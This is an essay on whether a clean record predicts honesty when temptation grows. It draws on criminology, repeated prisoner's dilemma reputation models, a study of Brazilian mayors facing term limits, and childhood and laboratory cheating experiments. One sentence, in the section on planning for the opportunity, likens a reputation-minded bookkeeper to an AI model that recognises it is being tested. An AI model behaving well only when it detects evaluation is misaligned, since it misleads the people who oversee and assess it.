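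The 2018 analysis is also weak because only 125 of its 190,508 hours included a crime. The teenagers largely chose their own company, too, so some may have gone out with friends because they already planned to steal something. The immobiliser rule did not have this problem, because car thieves had no say in which cars got immobilisers.

Xun, Roman and colleagues, in *Morality–Environment Interactions and Youth Crime*, found that weak moral rules and risky settings amplified each other's effects on crime among British teenagers, but in China even their separate effects were weaker and less consistent. The British sample had 716 members, like the Peterborough one, so the two may well be the same, in which case only the Chinese data are new.

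Crime-prone people may be less sensitive than others to some features of a situation. Lab Manager's *Understanding Who Commits Which Crimes* describes a survey experiment with 5,400 young Danes. Ernst Fehr, an economist and one of the researchers, says the people most prone to crime are the least responsive to stricter sanctions. An owner who relies on the threat of prosecution may therefore deter mainly the people who were least likely to steal.

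### If this situation, then that behaviour

The Peterborough researchers ranked people on a single scale from less to more crime-prone. The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in the 1990s that such rankings leave out much of what is stable about a person. They held that people have lasting patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour", and that averaging over situations removes these patterns.

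Some of their evidence came from a summer camp, where Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright recorded how children behaved in different social situations. Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children* shows two children who were about equally aggressive overall but differed greatly in which situations made them aggressive.

Two bookkeepers could differ in the same way. Suppose one pads her expenses whenever her colleagues do, and the other is scrupulous until somebody humiliates her, and then takes what she thinks the firm owes her. They might be equally honest on average, but an owner with a bad temper would be safer hiring the first, and an owner whose staff all cheat on their expenses would be safer hiring the second. An owner who knows only how often each has misbehaved can't tell which to hire.

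These patterns resemble Doris's "local" traits, but Mischel and Shoda are more optimistic about character because they treat the whole pattern as the person's personality.

### How a constrained record hides the difference

A small table of invented rates shows where the views part. The figures are thefts per 1,000 opportunities.

| | Second signature required | Sole signing power |
|---|---|---|
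| Low-propensity bookkeeper | 0.1 | 1 |
| High-propensity bookkeeper | 0.2 | 20 |

The two rows would be identical if only opportunity mattered, and the two columns would be identical if only propensity mattered. Few criminologists hold either extreme. Clarke accepts that people differ, and Gottfredson and Hirschi accept that a theft needs something to steal. They disagree about whether differences in opportunity or in propensity are larger, and about which are easier to change.

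In this example, both matter a great deal. Sole signing power makes the low-propensity bookkeeper ten times as likely to steal at each opportunity, and the high-propensity one a hundred times as likely. An owner who has given sole signing power to the high-propensity bookkeeper can cut the rate from 20 to 1 by replacing her with the low-propensity one, or from 20 to 0.2 by requiring a second signature again.

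This difference barely shows in the old record. With 250 opportunities and a second signature, the low-propensity bookkeeper has a 97.5% chance of never stealing, and the high-propensity one 95.1%. Even if the firm detected every theft, a clean record would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 in favor of low propensity.

With sole signing power over the same 250 opportunities, the chances of never stealing are 78% and 0.6%. A clean record then has a likelihood ratio of about 120, which raises the owner's confidence from 90% to 99.9%. So if another applicant has spent ten years as sole signatory at a different firm, her clean record is far better evidence than the bookkeeper's, provided the firm would have caught her stealing and she did not know how closely it was watching.

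## The strategic view: good conduct lasts while it pays

On the strategic view, even a bookkeeper's ten honest years as sole signatory could be an investment in her future employment. If she expects employers to judge her on her record, she has a reason to keep it clean whatever her character, because she could lose every job that depends on it if a single theft became known.

Suppose that her job pays $10,000 a year more than she could earn elsewhere, that the firm has a one in two chance of catching and dismissing her if she steals, and that she keeps the money either way. The example ignores interest and the risk of prosecution. With ten years left before she retires, stealing puts $100,000 of extra pay at risk, an average loss of $50,000, so she will turn down any smaller sum. With one year left, the average loss is only $5,000, so a sum a tenth as large can tempt her, although neither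 her character nor the firm's checks have changed.

### When the game has no last round

Game theorists study this kind of choice with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Here the bookkeeper cooperates by being honest and defects by stealing, while the owner cooperates by paying a promised bonus and defects by withholding it. The payoffs to either player might be:

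| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects). But if both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition can change this. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that the game continues, and that both players use grim punishment, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. A player who always cooperates can expect R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

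R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If the chance of another round is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. If the chance is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 points and defecting about 5.7, so the threat of punishment is no longer enough to deter defection.

A long future makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

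### When both players know the last round

Now suppose the game lasts exactly ten rounds and both players know it. No rounds follow round ten, so neither player has a reason to cooperate in it, and both defect. In round nine, each knows the other will defect in round ten whatever happens, so cooperating can't bring any later benefit, and both defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Two selfish players who follow it get 10 points each, when cooperating throughout would have given them 30 each.

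The argument holds only if both players know exactly when the game ends, know that the other knows, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from this shared knowledge makes cooperation possible again. A bookkeeper with a fixed retirement date is therefore more worrying than one who might stay a few more years.

### Imitating an honest player

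Backward induction also assumes that each player is certain the other is selfish. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) replaced that certainty with a small chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

Suppose the owner thinks the bookkeeper might be committed in this way. For simplicity, assume that the owner either defects throughout or cooperates until betrayed, and that a selfish bookkeeper would defect throughout. Over ten rounds, cooperating earns the owner 30 points against a committed bookkeeper and 9 against a selfish one, while defecting earns 14 and 10. Cooperating risks 1 point to gain 16, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the bookkeeper is committed is more than 1 in 17, or about 6%.

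A selfish bookkeeper can exploit this. If she defects in round one, she reveals that she is selfish, both players defect in every later round by backward induction, and she finishes with 14 points. If she imitates a committed cooperator for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, she could finish with 32. If selfish bookkeepers do imitate, the owner has even more reason to cooperate early on, because both types will cooperate then.

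The last few rounds are complicated, since each player would like to defect just before the other does. But Kreps and colleagues proved that a selfish player imitates with certainty until a limited number of rounds remain, and that this number doesn't depend on the game's length. With the payoffs above and a 1% chance of commitment, it is at most 602. A selfish player would therefore cooperate for at least the first 9,398 rounds of a 10,000-round game, and probably for much longer, because the bound is loose.

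During all that time the imitator and the real cooperator have identical records, so the observer, in the paper's words, "infers nothing" from them. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability that the player is committed is still 1% after 9,398 clean rounds. The record of the bookkeeper who was waiting for a $100,000 prize also had a likelihood ratio of 1, but nothing in her old job had been worth stealing, whereas the imitator turns down a real gain in every round.

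The imitation can also continue when it fools nobody. In one variation of the model, the owner knows that the bookkeeper is selfish, but the bookkeeper isn't sure that the owner knows. She keeps up the act in the hope that the owner believes it, and the owner plays along because both of them earn more that way.

### Ten-round games in the laboratory

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 students each played 25 ten-round games for money, with a new anonymous opponent each time. In the third game, only 4 of the 18 pairs had an unbroken run of cooperation from the start. In games 23 and 24, all 18 did. But the students also came to plan their defection earlier. The average round in which they intended to defect fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25.

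The researchers could study intentions because the students wrote down a reason for every decision. Conduct alone often didn't show what a student had planned, because in 198 of 621 cases the opponent defected first. Three students wrote that they would never defect first, as a matter of principle. In the early rounds, nobody could have distinguished them by their conduct from classmates who were planning to defect in round eight.

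Selten and Stoecker objected that a theory of fully rational reputation-building predicts this pattern from the first game, whereas their students took a dozen games to reach it. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested the reputation model directly by varying whether players could build a reputation and what they believed about their opponents. The results supported the model's predictions, though the players also needed practice. Cooperation in the first round rose from 36% in the first game to 86% in the last, while cooperation in the final round fell from 14% to zero.

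Those percentages come from *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), which reanalysed five earlier experiments and reported a new one. In the new experiment, players met in games of four or eight rounds, with either a modest or a large temptation to defect, and most played 30 games. For each version, we can calculate the lowest probability of the partner returning cooperation that would make cooperating worthwhile in a player's eyes, like the owner's 1 in 17.

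| Game | Chance needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 and 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 1–15 and 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, large temptation | 100% | 29%, 20% | 4%, 3% |
| 4 rounds, modest temptation | 41% | 49%, 45% | 10%, 4% |
| 8 rounds, large temptation | 41% | 49%, 57% | 8%, 4% |
| 8 rounds, modest temptation | 19% | 80%, 88% | 9%, 3% |

The two middle games differ in length but require the same confidence in the partner, and their first-round cooperation rates were statistically indistinguishable. This is good evidence for the strategic view, because it suggests that a longer game encourages cooperation mainly by making cooperation more valuable, not because people struggle to reason backwards through more rounds.

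In the most favourable game, players cooperated more in the first round and less in the last as they gained experience. An observer who saw only the first rounds would have concluded that they were becoming more trustworthy. Most had settled on a threshold strategy, cooperating until a chosen round as long as their partner did and defecting from then on. The round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one earlier for every ten games played.

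### A month of games

These experiments were too short to show whether cooperation eventually disappears. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) recruited players online and had them play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 consecutive weekdays. Of the 113 who started, 94 finished.

For about a week, players defected earlier and earlier in their games, as backward induction would suggest, and then this trend stopped. A majority of 58 had drifted towards defecting in one of the last few rounds. In at least 80% of their games from day seven onwards, the other 36 players (38%) kept cooperating for as long as their partner did. They earned less money than the majority on every day after the first.

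By the second week, members of the majority first defected in about round eight on average, so someone who watched only the first six rounds of each game could barely have told the two groups apart, even after hundreds of games. Round ten was far more diagnostic. If the partner had cooperated until then, it would have separated the groups almost at once, because one group nearly always cooperated in that round and the other nearly always defected.

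Some players became defectors without having planned to. One reported cooperating at first, noticing that partners kept cheating at the end, and then defecting in the last round, later in the ninth and finally in the eighth. Mao and colleagues concluded that they would have substantially overestimated the number of lasting cooperators if they had run only one session. An imitator and a sincere cooperator who will give up after enough bad treatment look the same on the first day, but an employer who wants to keep people honest would have to treat them differently.

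The 36 may not have been acting on principle. In the exit survey, some cited fairness or their partner's interests, but others said that cooperating was rational in such a long study, where they might meet the same people again. If that had been the main motive, cooperation should have dropped towards the end of the month. After day seven, however, the point at which players first defected did not change significantly from day to day, which suggests that most of the 36 were not simply waiting for the last day. In the experiment *Facing the Grim Truth*, some people playing against robots also showed a persistent bias towards cooperation, although a robot has no interests to protect.

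The studies disagree about how much lasting cooperators affect everyone else. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, cooperation survived indefinitely if they made up more than about 10% of players, because selfish players then found it worthwhile to cooperate for most of the game. In simulations by Embrey and colleagues, removing the most cooperative players had only a limited effect on how fast cooperation broke down. The players Embrey and colleagues studied may have differed from Mao's online volunteers, and they had much less time to learn what others would do.

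### Last terms in office

Term limits make it possible to test the strategic view outside the laboratory. Brazilian mayors may serve at most two consecutive terms, and in 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan's *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011) used the audits of 476 municipalities to compare first-term mayors, who could seek re-election, with second-term mayors, who could not.

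The audits uncovered some brazen schemes. The municipality of Itapetinga posted calls for school lunch bids one hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother applied in time.

Corruption affected 5.5% of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors, a difference of about 27% by the paper's calculation. After adjusting for differences between the mayors and municipalities, the gap was 2.7 percentage points. The prospect of an election therefore seems to restrain mayors only partly, since first-term mayors also stole a good deal.

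Ferraz and Finan include a model that explains why voters may be unable to screen out corrupt mayors. Let π be the share of candidates who are honest, and λ the chance that a corrupt mayor behaves well in the first term to win a second. Honest mayors always behave well. The probability that a mayor with a clean first term is honest is then

π / (π + (1 − π)λ)

If half of all candidates are honest and only a fifth of corrupt ones restrain themselves, a clean first term raises the probability that an incumbent is honest from 50% to 83%. If four-fifths restrain themselves, it rises only to 56%. As with visible supervision, voters learn less from good behaviour when deterrence is stronger. An employer who promises promotion for a clean record likewise learns less from that record.

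### Whether the mayors changed or were different people

The study compares two groups of mayors in the same period and doesn't follow individuals from one term to the next, so the gap could come from selection. Second-term mayors have all won re-election, and if the skills that win elections also help people steal, they might have been more corrupt all along. Selection could also narrow the gap, because voters may remove the most corrupt mayors after one term. In that case, the true effect of losing the prospect of re-election would be larger than the gap.

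One way Ferraz and Finan tried to rule out the first possibility was to look at municipalities where the previous mayor had narrowly won or lost, so that chance largely decided whether there was a second-term mayor. The gap there was 2.8 to 4.7 points, depending on the statistical method, though some estimates were imprecise. This makes it unlikely that differences between municipalities explain the result, but the comparison is still between experienced winners and newcomers.

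They then compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and who were presumably just as skilled at politics. The gap grew to 4.0 points. But this comparison is flawed because the audits had changed who won. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006) reports that publishing the results reduced an incumbent's chance of re-election by about 20%, so the first-term mayors who survived may have been unusually clean. When the researchers instead used first-term mayors they would have expected to win without an audit, the gap was 3.4 points.

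Second-term mayors have also had longer to learn how to steal, but they were still 3.8 points more corrupt than first-term mayors who had held the office years earlier. The two groups did not clearly differ in violations that voters would rarely notice, such as poorly stored medicine or a contract with too few bidders. If second-term mayors had merely become better at breaking rules, they should have committed more of these violations too. Together, the tests make selection and experience unlikely to explain the whole gap, but ruling either out would require data on the same mayors in both terms.

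One result fits the opportunity view better. First- and second-term mayors differed little in municipalities with local media or a public prosecutor, but the gap was about 9 points in those without local media. If re-election were the only restraint, the gap should be largest where voters can find out what the mayor is doing. Journalists and prosecutors probably act as guardians, restraining even mayors who have no election left to win.

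### Planning for the opportunity

The opportunity view and the strategic view both predict that a bookkeeper may steal once she has sole signing power, but they explain her earlier honesty differently. On the opportunity view, she was honest because she had little chance to steal, and she need not have thought about what would happen when the partner retired. On the strategic view, she saw the change coming and may have turned down real chances to steal because she needed a clean record to get the signing power.

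The strategic view also predicts that conduct can change even when access stays the same. The Brazilian mayors had the same powers in both terms, but only in the first did they have another election to win. An opportunity theorist could reply that the risk of losing office is part of the opportunity, so stealing in a second term is simply less risky. That is fair, but it means that an employer has to consider more than locks and signatures, including how little the bookkeeper has left to lose in her last month.

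This weakens the case for preferring an applicant who has already been a sole signatory. Her record shows that she resisted temptation, but if she was hoping for a better job, she had a reason to resist that will disappear once she gets it. Starting her on small sums has the same weakness if she expects larger ones to follow, and so does testing an AI model that recognises the test. Her conduct would be more informative when she didn't expect to be judged again, such as in the final weeks of a job she was leaving for good.

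The owner can also make sure that the bookkeeper always has something to lose. Suppose she would forfeit a $60,000 pension if the firm caught her stealing. In her last year, a theft would then put $70,000 at risk instead of $10,000, and with the same one in two chance of discovery, the smallest sum worth stealing would rise from $5,000 to $35,000. The owner still would not know whether she was honest, but would rely less on her honesty.

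## Does honesty carry over from one situation to another?

Because the bookkeeper's payments were countersigned, they offered no temptation that would test her honesty. Her conduct in small matters that nobody checked, such as sick days and expense claims, could provide the missing evidence, but only if honesty carries over from one kind of situation to another.

On the propensity view, honesty should carry over, so someone who is honest about small expenses will tend to be more honest than most with the firm's account. On the interaction view, people behave consistently when the same situation recurs but are much less consistent across different kinds of situations. The strategic view implies that honesty carries over only between situations where getting caught has similar consequences, so a child's conduct in front of a teacher is a poor guide to what the child does alone.

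The opportunity view is compatible with almost any degree of consistency in people's honesty. It predicts that average cheating will vary a great deal between situations, but a situation that doubles everyone's chance of cheating leaves the ranking from most to least honest unchanged. Psychologists usually measure consistency with correlations, which depend on where people stand relative to each other, so a correlation doesn't prove whether opportunity matters, however high or low it is.

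### The Character Education Inquiry

The classic evidence comes from the Character Education Inquiry, a five-year project at Teachers College, Columbia University. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May directed the project and published its results between 1928 and 1930. They gave 33 behavioural tests to 10,865 children in 23 American communities, according to *Vindicating virtue* (Croom, 2014). The children were aged 8 to 16, and most were in the fifth to eighth grades.

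The tests had to look like ordinary school life so that the children wouldn't suspect anything. As Fairchild (2006) describes in a doctoral thesis, an outside examiner took over from the teacher, gave the instructions and then ignored the class, often reading a newspaper. The children had a real chance to cheat and no visible guardian, so these situations tested honesty far better than the bookkeeper's countersigned payments did.

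To detect copying, Hartshorne and May printed two versions of a test that looked the same but had different answers. They seated the children so that neighbours had different versions and anyone who copied would copy wrong answers. They tried this on some sixth-graders and two large university classes, but dropped the method because the results were too ambiguous to interpret.

False scoring was easier to prove. The children took a test, such as a vocabulary test with 120 questions, and the researchers collected the papers and secretly copied them. At a later lesson they handed back the originals with an answer key and asked the children to mark their own work. They then compared the originals with the copies to find every answer a child had changed. In other tests, the researchers inferred cheating from success that was very unlikely without it. Children had to solve puzzles with their eyes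 shut, and the chance of solving one wooden block puzzle three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096.

In the main stealing test, each child received a box containing puzzles and a dime. The dime seemed to belong to a puzzle that the class was not asked to solve, and the children returned the boxes to a large container at the front of the room. The researchers had numbered the boxes to match the seating plan, so they knew who had kept the money. To measure lying, they asked the children whether they had cheated on the earlier tests and also asked questions about good and bad conduct that invited flattering answers.

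The second volume added tests of generosity and self-control. In one test, the examiner put a small combination safe on each desk, said that whoever opened it could keep the penny inside, and told the children to leave it alone until they had finished their written work. He noted the position of the dial each time he collected papers.

Croom reports an average correlation of about 0.20 between pairs of tests of honesty, altruism or self-control, and 0.23 for the altruism tests. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means a child in the more honest half on one test has a 56% chance of being in the more honest half on another.

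Hartshorne and May concluded that "neither deceit nor honesty are unified character traits". They argued that a child's conduct depends on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations, and on whether they understand what the conduct implies. They called this view the doctrine of specificity. They expected little from general lessons about honesty and advised schools to give pupils regular practice in specific honest habits.

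Some of Hartshorne and May's other findings fit this doctrine less well. Deception ran in families about as strongly as eye colour, and whatever consistency the pupils had was present before fifth grade and increased little by eighth. Gottfredson and Hirschi would expect both findings. Hartshorne and May could reply that brothers and sisters learn the same habits at home. They also found that more intelligent children cheated less, but this is hard to interpret, because a child who knows most of the words on a vocabulary test has few answers to change.

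### The common factor

Later researchers went back to the same data and found more consistency. Maller (1934), in *General and Specific Factors in Character*, applied a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman had developed for intelligence tests. If a single factor is all that links four tests, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their separate correlations with that factor. It follows that

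*r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first test and the second, and so on. Maller identified a common factor running through the tests of character, which he took to be a readiness to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later. That is close to what Gottfredson and Hirschi would call self-control.

But tests can meet this condition exactly even when the common factor is weak. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.20, both products are 0.04. Each test then correlates at √0.20, or about 0.45, with the common factor, so the factor accounts for only a fifth of the variation in children's scores on that test. The psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the honesty tests in 1963. He thought that children did have some general tendency towards honesty, but agreed with Hartshorne and May that nobody could sort them into the honest and the dishonest.

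### Adding up many small tests

Seymour Epstein, from the late 1970s, and Philippe Rushton and colleagues, in the 1980s, defended traits by arguing that one act is a poor measure of a person, just as one question is a poor measure of someone's knowledge of history. A child may leave the dime because a friend was watching or because the box went back too soon. When many tests are aggregated, such accidents tend to cancel out, and whatever the tests have in common adds up.

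If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, the total of *n* tests has a reliability of

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

which is also its expected correlation with the total of *n* other tests of the same kind. Its correlation with a single new test is the square root of reliability × *r*. The table gives both for the Inquiry's overall average of 0.20 and for the 0.23 of the altruism tests. The row for 29 tests matches the number of opportunities to cheat that Hartshorne and May devised.

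| Tests added together | Reliability (*r* = 0.20) | Correlation with one new test (*r* = 0.20) | Reliability (*r* = 0.23) | Correlation with one new test (*r* = 0.23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 29 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Both camps can cite the same data because they are predicting different things. Epstein and Rushton wanted to predict how people behave on the whole, which nine tests do well. If the correlation between individual tests is *r* = 0.20, a child in the more honest half on nine tests has about a 74% chance of being in the more honest half on nine others. The child's chance of being in the more honest half on a single new test is 62%, and using more than nine tests to make the prediction could not raise it above 65%.

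The owner is mostly asking how the bookkeeper will behave in one new situation, with sole signing power. Adding up ten years of expense claims and sick days can give her a very reliable measure of the bookkeeper's general honesty, but that measure may predict behavior in the new situation only modestly.

The ceiling of 0.45 is a little too low for her, though, because the bookkeeper will meet the new situation hundreds of times. A single test is unpredictable partly because of luck on the day, which averages out over repeated occasions. Suppose that the same children's results on two rounds of the same test have a correlation of 0.50. The general factor's correlation with a child's long-run conduct in that situation would then be √(0.20/0.50), or 0.63. The rest of the variation would come from lasting habits specific to the situation, which no amount of evidence from other situations would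 reveal.

The Inquiry's own figures provide slight evidence of such habits. Fairchild notes that Hartshorne and May put the reliability of their five service tests, which measured cooperation and charity, at 0.80 or more. But five tests with an average correlation of 0.23 with one another should have a reliability of only 0.60. Hartshorne and May were most likely estimating how closely the scores would repeat if the same children retook the five tests. If so, the children were more consistent within each situation than between situations, as the interaction view predicts.

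### When a low correlation hides a strict order

A correlation can also be low because one situation is much more tempting than another. Suppose 50 of 100 children change answers on a test they mark themselves, and only 10 take the dime, all of whom also changed answers. These children are perfectly consistent in the sense that nobody who resists the stronger temptation gives in to the weaker one. Yet the correlation between the two acts is only 0.33.

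Here, every child who left the answers alone also left the dime alone. But of the 90 children who left the dime, 40 changed their answers. That is 44%, hardly better than the 50% among all the children. An honest record therefore helps predict behavior in situations less tempting than the ones it covers, but it is nearly useless for predicting behavior in more tempting ones, which is what the bookkeeper's owner wants to do.

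This can explain only part of the Inquiry's result, because many of its tests measured how much a child cheated as well as whether the child cheated. It also assumes that every child finds the same situations tempting. A boy who cares about winning races and not at all about spelling will be most tempted in different situations from a boy who cares only about spelling, so their thresholds could not be placed on a single scale.

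### The philosophers' dispute

Philosophers have used the Inquiry to attack the idea of broad, or "global", traits, which Harman and Doris doubt most people have. They argue that this doubt, if justified, is a serious problem for ethical theories in Aristotle's tradition, which they take to assume that virtues and vices are common. Croom quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who cites Hartshorne and May to show that someone who doesn't steal may still cheat.

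The case rests more on studies of helping than of honesty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman and Doris concentrated on compassion, a sensible choice because psychologists had studied helping far more than other moral conduct. In a well-known 1973 experiment, 40 seminary students each walked past a man slumped and groaning in an alley. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. The situation had a striking effect, but the experiment cannot show whether the students were inconsistent, because the experimenters observed each of them only once. The Inquiry is better evidence on that point because it tested the same children repeatedly.

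Defenders of Aristotle most often reply that virtue is rare, as he and Plato both thought, so finding that most people in an experiment lack it doesn't count against his theory. That may save the theory, but it is little help to an employer deciding whether to trust an ordinary bookkeeper.

Rachana Kamtekar's reply is more useful to the owner. She argues that consistency depends on a person's own values and goals, so conduct that looks erratic to an observer may make sense to the person acting. A child might think peeping is part of the fun of a party game and taking a dime is theft. Hartshorne and May counted both as deceit, but a child who peeped and left the dime would have been consistent by the child's own standards. Likewise, a bookkeeper who takes stationery home may see no connection between that and taking money from the firm's account. The owner would need to know what the bookkeeper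 counts as stealing before drawing conclusions from the missing envelopes.

### From the laboratory to the tram

Researchers have more recently checked whether people who cheat in an experiment also cheat outside it. In *Do cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field?*, Potters and Stoop (2016) had participants play a guessing game in which improbably high winnings indicated cheating. They paid everyone by bank transfer, deliberately overpaid some, and sent an e-mail stating the correct amount and asking whether the money had arrived. The correlation between cheating in the game and keeping quiet about the overpayment was 0.31.

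That figure may be too high for people in general. According to a reader's online notes on *Do cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field*, the study had 102 participants, and the 50 who received an extra €5 were the 25 highest and 25 lowest scorers. Comparing only the extremes inflates a correlation. If scores follow a bell curve and the 0.31 comes from those 50 people, the correlation among all participants would be about 0.23. But some high scorers were just lucky, which lowers the correlation.

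Fare dodging on public transport offers a more natural test, because passengers choose to cheat without prompting from a researcher. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, gave passengers laboratory tasks and found that those who behaved dishonestly in the tasks were more likely to dodge fares. But fare dodgers who had just been fined behaved more honestly in the tasks than other fare dodgers, except when the researchers gave the task a realistic context. An employer who tested someone soon after a fine could therefore overestimate their honesty.

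*Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct* (Cohn and Maréchal, 2018) examined whether cheating in an experiment was linked to quite different behaviour at school. Pupils tossed a coin in private and reported the results for money. Those who cheated were more likely to disrupt lessons, skip homework and miss school. The 162 pupils came from eight classes in two Swiss schools, according to the University of Michigan's *‘Harmless’ cheating in the lab linked to misbehavior in real life*. This supports the propensity view more than a link between two kinds of cheating would, because skipping homework is the sort of minor imprudence Gottfredson and Hirschi expect alongside crime.

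Cohn, Maréchal and Noll found a similar link among prisoners, whose cheating in an experiment correlated with their offences against prison rules. But prisoners also cheated more after the researchers reminded them of their criminal identity. The study is therefore evidence both that people differ in lasting ways and that the situation changes how they behave.

Not every study has found that cheating carries over. Albertazzi's *Will cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field?* reports an experiment with 249 participants at the University of Essex that could identify each liar. Participants silently chose a colour from a list of 60 and then said whether it appeared in any of three shorter lists, which paid £1, £3 or £5. None of the original colours was in the shorter lists, so the 59% who claimed a prize were all lying. A few days later, participants reported their total earnings and collected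 that amount in cash. Most of the liars claimed no more than they had earned, and lying in the first task did not correlate significantly with overclaiming in the second. A die-rolling task in the same experiment did show a weak correlation. So few people overclaimed that the correlation would have been small even if people's thresholds followed a strict order, as in the dime example.

### The same people on three tasks

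Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, used the Inquiry's method in a modern laboratory. They gave 63 students, mostly of sports science, three chances to exaggerate. The students looked at pairs of pictures and said whether they could spot a difference, though half the pairs were identical. They also counted the balls they threw into a bucket and timed how long they could hold a chin-up, while a hidden camera recorded what they really did.

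Eight students were honest on all three tasks, 28 cheated on one, 17 on two and 10 on all three. This is about what one would expect if students' conduct on one task were unrelated to their conduct on the others, in which case 6 to 9 would have been honest on all three and 7 to 10 would have cheated on all three. (These are ranges because the paper's counts by task add up to 103 instances of cheating, but its counts by student add up to 92.) Leisge and colleagues nevertheless describe dishonesty as relatively stable. They base this on a test that failed to find variation above a chosen threshold, which is weak evidence of stability in so small a sample. Some of the apparent cheating may also have been honest error, since a single mistaken "yes" among 40 identical pairs was enough to classify a student as dishonest.

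The students earned 3 to 5 cents for each success and took home less than €5 on average. The gains were small in the other studies too. Hartshorne and May's children could take a dime, Potters and Stoop's participants could keep €5, and nobody at Essex could claim more than £26. These studies are therefore much better at detecting petty thieves than at detecting a bookkeeper who is waiting for a chance to steal $100,000.

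## How stakes and the risk of being caught change cheating

Sole signing power would give the bookkeeper access to far more money than any of those studies offered, and would make theft much harder to notice. Her honesty with small, supervised sums is a good guide to how she would use that power only if neither change affects her behavior much. Economists have studied both changes by varying the reward for cheating and the risk of being caught, though never with rewards anywhere near $100,000.

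### A die that nobody else sees

The usual method comes from Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*. They asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the first result. A one paid 1 Swiss franc (about $0.80), a two paid 2 francs and so on up to five, but a six paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged the students to keep rolling, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so nobody could tell the first roll from the number left showing.

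As with a private coin toss, only the group's results could show that anyone had lied. Honest students would have claimed each of the six payoffs about equally often, but the 389 first-time participants did not:

| Francs claimed | Share of students | Share if everyone were honest | Chance that a student claiming this is always honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 16.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 16.7% | 89% |
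| 2 | 11.6% | 16.7% | 56% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 16.7% | 51% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 16.7% | 24% |
| 5 | 35.0% | 16.7% | 18% |

Nobody gains by claiming zero, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi assumed that everyone who did so was honest and had rolled a six. Honest people roll a six one time in six, so the 6.4% who claimed zero imply that about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%, are honest whatever they roll. If a share *m* of students always claims the maximum of 5 francs, and a sixth of the others roll a five and say so, then *m* + (1 − *m*)/6 equals the 35% who claimed 5 francs, and *m* is about 22%. Both figures are upper limits. The remaining students, about two in five, cheated less thoroughly. More of them claimed 4 francs than can have rolled a four, perhaps because 4 looks less suspicious than 5.

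The last column follows from the same assumptions. Always-honest students who rolled a five make up 6.4% of the group, and 35% of the group claimed 5 francs, so only 18% of those claims came from always-honest students.

A low claim in this table is a poor guide to what the same person will do next time. Of 53 students who claimed one of the four lowest payoffs and later took part again, 35 claimed one of the two highest on their second visit. If everyone had reported their rolls honestly, about 18 would have done so. Among all 111 students who came back, the share claiming one of the two highest payoffs rose from 52% to 77%. Some may not have believed at first that they couldn't be caught.

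An owner who wanted to test one bookkeeper this way would have to trace the bookkeeper's answers to detect cheating, but a dishonest bookkeeper who knew the answers could be traced might not cheat. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2023) explain in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* that they chose private tasks because people cheat much less when researchers can trace their answers. Hartshorne and May avoided this problem in their tests of schoolchildren only by deceiving the children.

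### Larger prizes

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payoffs for some students, to a maximum of 15 francs, and found no clear change. But the comparison was weak. Nine of the 80 students playing for the larger sums claimed nothing, compared with two of the 79 in the matching group. Multiplying these shares by six, as before, gives an estimate that 68% of the first group and 15% of the second were always honest. Since both groups were students from the same sessions, that large a difference is mostly luck with the dice.

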